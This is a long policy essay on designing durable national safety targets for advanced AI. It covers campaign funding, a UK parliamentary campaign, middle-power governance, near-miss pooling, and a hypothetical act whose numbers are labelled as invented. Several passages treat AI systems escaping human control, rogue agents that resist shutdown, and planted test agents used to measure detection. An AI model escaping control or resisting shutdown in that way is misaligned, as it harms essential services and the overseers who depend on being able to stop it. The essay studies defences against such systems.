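Other opponents of regulation stress the benefits the public would lose. Reason points to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. It cut prediction time from years to hours and the cost of early drug discovery by 30 to 70%. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, argues that a bill making developers strictly liable for "unreasonably dangerous" AI would have discouraged the experiments that led to AlphaFold. People who would have lived longer with an earlier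 drug can't campaign against the rule that delayed it, so politicians may give such losses too little weight.

The argument is stronger against broad liability than against the FRONTIER Act. AlphaFold is a specialised system that took far less computing than the Act's threshold, so audits of the largest general-purpose models would not have applied to it. The larger models also have benefits, including much faster programming, and a ban or long pause would put some of these at risk.

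Reason also notes that cars kill more than 40,000 Americans a year and no sensible official would ban them. This is a good reply to Sanders and Casar. But governments still regulated cars, and most national safety targets come from road safety.

### Campaign money

Two rival funding networks spent about $117 million on the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which favours stricter rules, spent $63 million, and that Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Both supported candidates from both parties, and both got much of their money from the technology industry. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action. Donors to Leading the Future include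 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

By early November, 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported had won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its record is less impressive than it looks. The most direct contest between the two groups was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost. But some of Leading the Future's spending went badly. It spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and came out in favour of state AI rules.

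Campaign spending is also a poor guide to what voters endorsed, since some of the ads barely touched on AI. One ad for a Texas Republican praised him as a Trump conservative and, on technology, mentioned only American investment. The spending may matter more after the election, when a group that wants to stop a bill can concentrate on 41 senators or the president, while a group that wants a law has to win over both chambers and the White House.

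### Britain's 125 signatures

Some evidence about British politicians comes from a campaign by ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants to prevent superintelligence. The group asks members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies to sign a four-sentence statement, and 125 had signed by 5 May 2026, according to an assessment that lgonza co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum. Both authors disclose a potential conflict of interest, because they belong to a community that works with ControlAI and let the group comment on a draft.

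ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists supporters from across British politics, including a former Conservative AI minister, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds, the Green MP Ellie Chowns and Arlene Foster, a former leader of Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionists. Of the 125 supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, but that means only about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons.

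Signatories also commit to less than the campaign suggests. ControlAI's supporters describe the statement as recognising the risk of human extinction. Its first sentence only reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company leaders "have stated" that reducing this risk should be a global priority, which an MP can accept without sharing their fear. The second praises the benefits of specialised AI for growth and public services. The third goes further than the first, stating that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. The last calls on the UK to deliver on "its promise" of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so Labour MPs who sign are supporting party policy, while opposition MPs who sign are criticising the government for not carrying it out. The statement contains no numbers, dates or spending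 commitments.

Still, getting these signatures took some persuasion. About three staff worked on the parliamentary campaign, starting without contacts in December 2024. Of the politicians they met who had not already supported it, about half signed. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who don't, so the other MPs would be harder to win over.

Earlier campaigns suggest that MPs' signatures can help to pass a law but don't keep parties in agreement. In the campaign for what became the Climate Change Act, 412 MPs (64% of the Commons) signed a motion of support, but the Conservatives now want to repeal the Act. A network of Conservative MPs who supported environmental policies shrank from more than 130 members to 49 after the party's heavy defeat in 2024. Many members were no longer in parliament, though they hadn't necessarily changed their minds.

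Industry has much better access to ministers. The assessment counted 530 meetings about AI between ministers and companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, against about one for ControlAI. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, and a minister responsible for technology would have to meet technology companies anyway. But access to ministers still matters, because they decide whether to introduce a bill.

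An amendment from March 2026 is stronger evidence of cross-party agreement than the statement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, a power similar to the one in Lieu and Moran's bill. A Commons vote on it would be better evidence of support than the 125 names on the statement, because Labour MPs who signed might have to choose between the amendment and their own government.

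## Which conditions of lasting targets hold for advanced AI, and which do not?

Nine conditions seem to have helped safety targets last: agreement between political parties, harm that officials can count each year, known remedies, widely spread costs, domestic control of the hazard, one responsible agency, protected money, an independent reviewer and a hazard that changes slowly. Advanced AI fully meets none of them. A parliament could create the agency, the fund and the reviewer within a year or two, but catastrophes would still be too rare to count each year, and it couldn't slow development in another country. A target for advanced AI would need substitutes for the conditions that a parliament can't create.

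No target described so far met all nine conditions. Sweden kept its goal of zero road deaths through years without a clear lead agency, and the American reactor goals have lasted 40 years although the harm they are meant to limit is too rare to count. Meeting some conditions probably makes up for missing others to some extent, but AI lacks several at once.

Lessons from other hazards can still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found that the comparison helps even where the two fields differ. When a nuclear policy would fail for AI, it is useful to know why.

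| Condition | Where it mattered | Does it hold for advanced AI? | What could stand in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countable harm | Road deaths | Not for catastrophes | Near misses pooled across countries, planted tests |
| Known remedies | Swedish median barriers, cockpit terrain warnings | Largely for software flaws, not for models with aims of their own | Targets for detection and repair |
| Widely spread costs | Sweden's slow costs, New Zealand's speed limits | No, they fall on a few developers | Grants before penalties |
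| No party owns the goal | Sweden's vote, New Zealand's Road to Zero | Partly | A vote in parliament with opposition sponsors |
| Domestic control | Roads; New Zealand's methane target, which depended on other countries | Mostly only in the United States and China | Control of a country's own exposure |
| One responsible agency | Sweden's unclear leadership after 2010 | Rarely | One agency that answers for the numbers |
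| Protected money | The Dutch Delta Fund, New Zealand's closed climate fund | No | A fund that others also pay into |
| Independent reviewer | The Delta commissioner, Britain's climate committee | Partly, since testers rely on companies' goodwill | A reviewer chosen by parliament, with legal access |
| Slow change | Dikes and roads | No | A fixed goal with indicators that change every year |

### Agencies, money and reviewers

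*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, guidance and bills of 20 places that host no leading developer, including the European Union. It counts 144 bodies involved in governing general-purpose AI, about seven per place, but only nine of these were dedicated AI regulators. Eleven places had a body for evaluating AI, but only the EU's AI Office had the power to act on the results.

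Schwab and colleagues describe this as a gap in legal mandates rather than in technical skill, so a country could close it without waiting for an international agreement. For example, a law could require the health regulator, which already has power over hospitals, to respond to a bad test result within 30 days.

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, found a similar imbalance in 24 countries. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions, but fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used only public information, so it may have missed confidential arrangements.

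Spending on testing doesn't depend on having a large AI industry. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, cites a count of 59 notable AI models released by American developers in 2025 and one by British developers. Yet Britain spends several times as much on its testing institute as the United States does on its. Both institutes depend on ordinary budgets, which a new government can cut without changing any law.

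### Few developers, mostly abroad

A transport minister can rebuild a dangerous junction, but a minister in Nairobi or Oslo can't change how a California company trains its models. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, concludes in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries without leading developers should stop trying to. A foreign law changes what a developer does only if the developer would rather comply than ask Washington for help. Leicht argues that the American government now closely watches foreign rules for American technology companies and that European governments fear retaliation. The EU's data protection law spread around the world partly because officials worked out the details before the subject became politically prominent, whereas AI is already prominent.

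Developers can also comply without changing much. Schwab and colleagues cite the argument that a company can write different documents for each market while selling the same model everywhere. They also cite the counterargument that the EU's code of practice for developers asks for safety measures in the model itself, and that companies that sign it may apply those measures worldwide because making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

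But a country can have a target without controlling the source of the danger. The Dutch don't control the North Sea, but they can strengthen their dikes. Similarly, a country can't stop a foreign model from learning to find flaws in hospital software, but it can make its hospitals fix those flaws quickly. Leicht favours this kind of work. He expects criminals to target rich countries that are slow to build defences, and wants safety advocates to help governments prepare. His argument is therefore strong against targets for how companies develop AI, but it supports targets for reducing a country's own exposure.

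The comparison with dikes is limited because the sea rises slowly and engineers know how to build higher dikes, whereas nobody knows how to build an equivalent defence against an AI system that people can't shut down.

Governments can also influence foreign developers through the developers' customers. Schwab and colleagues describe guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates that isn't formally binding, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of AI creates no enforceable duty either, but suppliers who want contracts treat it as compulsory. These routes affect only the systems that banks and governments buy, so they don't constrain an attacker who downloads an open-weight model.

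### Rivalry between states

Sweden lost nothing to its neighbours by building median barriers, but a government that delays a new AI model for safety tests may worry that a rival will take the lead. This worry affects the two countries with the most control over developers.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the agreement has no means of enforcement or verification and is best seen as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. The channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed that humans should always take part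 in military decisions involving AI, but according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this.

Nuclear history suggests that binding agreements come late. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. According to one work that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it appeared to cement American dominance. The same work argues that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting the spread. A binding agreement on AI may also have to wait until both governments see the danger in the same way.

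Until then, the safest targets for a host country are probably those that don't slow a release. Developers could halve the time they take to notice a rogue agent without losing any of their lead, but a future government would find it hard to keep a promise to delay every model by six months.

Other countries could also check claims that the rivals can't check for themselves. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that technically capable mid-sized states can gain influence by running audits and certification. Both powers would have to accept the verifier, though, and China may not see every candidate as neutral. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains in November, and China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings. Finland and Norway did not sign it, but they belong to NATO.

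### Harms too rare to count

Officials can learn little about the risk of a catastrophe from years without one, so they need something more frequent to count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Schwab and colleagues treat such figures as an incomplete indicator. The count depends partly on how many people use AI and how many journalists write about it, so a government that promised to halve it would not control the result.

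Near misses are more informative, but a mid-sized country would see too few of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 300 serious near misses a year and one country has 2% of them, or six. If that country has three the next year, its risk may have halved, but even with no change in risk it would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. If ten such countries pool their reports and the total falls from 60 to 30, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

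Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses anywhere in their sample, and no body that combines reports from different companies. If the same fault appeared in three developers' models, no one would be responsible for noticing the pattern.

The closest existing foundation is Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November. The signatories recognise the value of sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm" and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. This is a weak commitment, and any pool of signals based on it would have large gaps because the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

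Some countries have tried to make reporting easier. India's guidelines separate reports from penalties, as NASA does for pilots. South Korean guidance asks banks to report even a concern that an incident may occur. British ministers are considering a legal duty to report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

Rare harms are also a political problem. Road crashes leave more families bereaved every week, and some of them campaign, but a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims to campaign about it. The published number of near misses may therefore be the only thing an opposition can quote.

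### Capabilities that change within months

The Dutch review their flood strategy every six years. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it would double 10 to 18 times between such reviews, and two or three times even between yearly ones.

Laws that contain technical numbers therefore become outdated quickly. Leicht calls the EU's AI Act "a snapshot of 2023's best and worst assumptions about AI". Countries also choose different numbers. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher and applies only together with two other conditions, so a model between the two thresholds faces extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea. The World Internet Conference avoids fixed numbers by defining the most advanced AI by its capabilities,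 but then somebody has to decide which models qualify.

Ziosi and colleagues list the timing of objectives among the unsolved problems of managing AI risk. A government that sets an objective early lacks information, but if it constantly revises the objective, nobody can plan around it. They also warn about comparing each new model only with the one before. Suppose a regulator allows each model to be up to 10% riskier than its predecessor. After 12 such steps, the newest model could be 3.1 times as risky as the first, even though every model passed.

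A partial answer is to fix some parts of the target and let others change. The long-term goal is defined by a harm and stays the same. Interim targets last about four years, and testers replace the tests behind them every year. Testers can keep the figures comparable by running the old and new tests side by side for a while, a method used in inflation statistics. Suppose today's models fail 8% of the old tests and 16% of the new, harder ones. A target of 4% on the old tests then becomes 8% on the new ones. This conversion is approximate, because the new tests will raise some models' failure rates more than others'. The errors add up, so after ten years the comparison with the starting point would be rough.

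The rules should also say who may revise tests and targets. An agency could replace tests or tighten a target by itself, but only parliament could loosen a target, and only after a reviewer had published an opinion. A mistaken target might then last longer, but parliament could still correct it, as New Zealand's parliament did with its methane target.

Neglect is a greater danger for AI targets than for road safety targets. Police count road deaths whatever the minister's priorities, but AI tests become less useful every month as developers learn what is in them. A government could weaken a target by not paying for new tests, and the results would probably still improve each year. To prevent this, the law could require the agency to publish "target not met" for any year in which testers have not renewed the tests by a fixed date.

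### What hosts and other countries could promise

The United States and China could make promises about development itself, because only the host country can reliably send inspectors into a developer's building. Either could commit to having an independent team test every advanced model before its developer uses it internally, or to cutting the time developers take to notice a rogue agent to four hours.

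Neither the United States nor China is close to doing so. Delo reports that no American federal law requires developers to tell the government about safety incidents, and that September's White House accord doesn't either. China has more power over its companies but no central AI safety body. It has sent officials from two agencies into its laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models, but many of its technical experts work in private research institutes that can't demand access.

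A country without leading developers could make promises about its public bodies and essential services. It would meet less resistance at home, since the companies with most to lose are foreign. Schwab and colleagues noticed that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile had drafted some of the most demanding duties for developers, while countries with larger AI industries preferred voluntary rules. None of the four bills has passed, so it is unclear whether governments become less ambitious as their AI industries grow. If so, the governments best placed to control developers will be the least willing to do it.

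France and Canada are in between. They host Mistral and Cohere, whose models were below the computing threshold that Schwab and colleagues used to define leading developers. Their governments could inspect a company at home, but most of the strongest models their citizens use would still come from abroad.

### The case against a national target

A critic could argue that a national target would make things worse. Ministers would announce that the country was on course and voters would relax, even though a few companies abroad would decide how large the danger was. The figures would reflect only the dangers officials understood when they wrote the tests. Staff would spend time on progress reports that they could have spent protecting hospitals. Leicht adds that safety advocates lose credibility when they ask a government to spend its limited influence on a global mission.

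False assurance is a very strong objection to a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, or to a promise of zero catastrophes, because nobody can tell whether the country is meeting the target. The objection is weaker against a statement such as "inspectors planted 400 harmless intrusions, and hospitals and power companies noticed 61% of them within a day". That figure doesn't imply that the country is safe, and it would probably worry people. But measured dangers would still attract more attention than unmeasured ones, as happened at the Bristol Eye Hospital. The reviewer should therefore report each year on dangers that no indicator covers and be able to propose a new indicator between scheduled revisions.

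The objection about influence is largely correct, and the best reply is to set targets for what the government itself does. Such targets may also broaden support. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that mid-sized countries can compete, and even lead, in adopting AI well across government and the economy. A hospital that can quickly spot a misbehaving AI agent can use agents for more tasks, so a party that cares mainly about growth has a reason to keep the target.

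Others would start with international agreements. In September, 22 leaders endorsed a declaration on human control of AI that calls on governments to explore a new institution under the United Nations. It isn't binding and specifies no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, the declarations from September and November are still voluntary. Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could enforce their existing laws against AI companies now.

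Trade rules might work faster than a treaty. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members open their combined markets only to companies that accept testing before release and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). A group of scientists suggested a similar condition in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). A developer might abandon one mid-sized market but would hesitate to abandon all of them. But each government would be tempted to drop out if Washington threatened tariffs or offered it a better deal.

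International commitments have a mixed record in the earlier cases. Sweden had to apply an EU directive on road safety that it had opposed, so an outside rule can bind a reluctant government. But New Zealand cut the link between its carbon market and its Paris Agreement pledge with an ordinary Act, and the EU postponed its AI duties for every member at once. Tying a target to an international commitment protects it from one country's election but exposes it to bargaining among all the countries involved.

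A smaller regional agreement may be more realistic. Norway will make the safety of advanced AI its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The next chair may have other priorities, so the effort would probably need to create something permanent, such as a shared testing team.

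### A design for the house-fire country

Suppose the house-fire country, which hosts no leading developer, passes an Advanced AI Safety Act in 2031. The Act's long-term goal is that nobody should die or be seriously injured because an AI system escaped human control, or because someone used one to attack an essential service such as a hospital or the power grid. The goal does not cover suicides after conversations with chatbots, which need a separate policy.

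The Act sets three interim targets (all the numbers are invented):

| Indicator | 2031 | Target for 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI systems in public bodies and essential services that independent testers examined in the past year | 20% | 90% |
| Typical time for an essential service to notice a harmless rogue agent that inspectors planted in its network | 9 days | 1 day |
| Serious software flaws that essential services fix within a week of a warning | 35% | 85% |

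The national cybersecurity agency is accountable for all three numbers, but a separate institute does the testing and plants the agents. If an AI system fails a test, the regulator for the relevant sector has 30 days to restrict the system or publish its reasons for not doing so.

A $100 million annual fund pays for the tests and for grants to hospitals and small water companies. The state provides half, and a levy on essential services provides the rest, much as Dutch water authorities pay half the cost of strengthening dikes. Grants begin immediately. Fines for ignoring serious flaws begin in 2033, a year before the next election, so the government that passed the Act also bears some of the blame for its costs. If it left the fines to its successor, many companies would wait to see who won the election, as the landlords did.

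The reviewer serves for seven years, and the government and the main opposition party must agree on the appointment. Each year the reviewer proposes a plan, and the cabinet must respond to it in its budget. The reviewer cannot delay bills, because members of the Knesset turned against Israel's commission over that power.

Abroad, the country requires proof of independent testing for government contracts. It pools its near-miss reports with those of other signatories of the Paris Declaration and publishes its test results in the common format the signatories have agreed to develop.

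This design would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and it does almost nothing to reduce the chance that a foreign developer loses control of a model. It could shorten the time such a system goes unnoticed inside a hospital's network, but if the worst predictions about superintelligent systems are right, faster detection may not help much.

### The same design under a hostile successor

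If a party that campaigned against "AI red tape" won 104 of the 200 seats in 2034, its easiest move would be to freeze the state's share of the fund. If the levy were frozen too and prices rose by 3% a year, the fund would buy 11% less after four years. Hospitals that receive more than they pay would object, but power companies that pay more than they receive might ask for further cuts, so the Dutch model of shared funding only partly protects the money.

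The planted agents are probably the weakest point in the design. A hospital director whose staff took nine days to notice one has good reason to want the exercises stopped, and the new minister would gladly agree. The grants would then continue as a subsidy, and nobody would know whether they worked. The Act therefore makes the exercise a condition of the grant. To end the exercises, the government would have to stop paying hospitals in its own members' districts or ask parliament to change the Act.

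The government could also let the tests become outdated, but the agency would then by default have to publish "target not met" each year. It could wait for the reviewer's term to end, but the term would run until 2038, the year of the next election.

Nothing in the design prevents repeal, and the party's response would depend largely on whether it voted for the Act in 2031. If it did, its members would probably keep the wording, move the 2035 targets to 2038 and trim the fund. If it opposed the Act, repeal would be much more likely. National was in a similar position with Road to Zero, which it had no part in.

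Few members would want to repeal the Act after a serious AI attack on a hospital in 2033. If nothing had happened, the new minister could say that the danger was exaggerated, and a successful policy would look much like an unnecessary one. The planted agents would help the Act's defenders, because a power company that takes nine days to notice an intruder is bad news even in a year without an attack.
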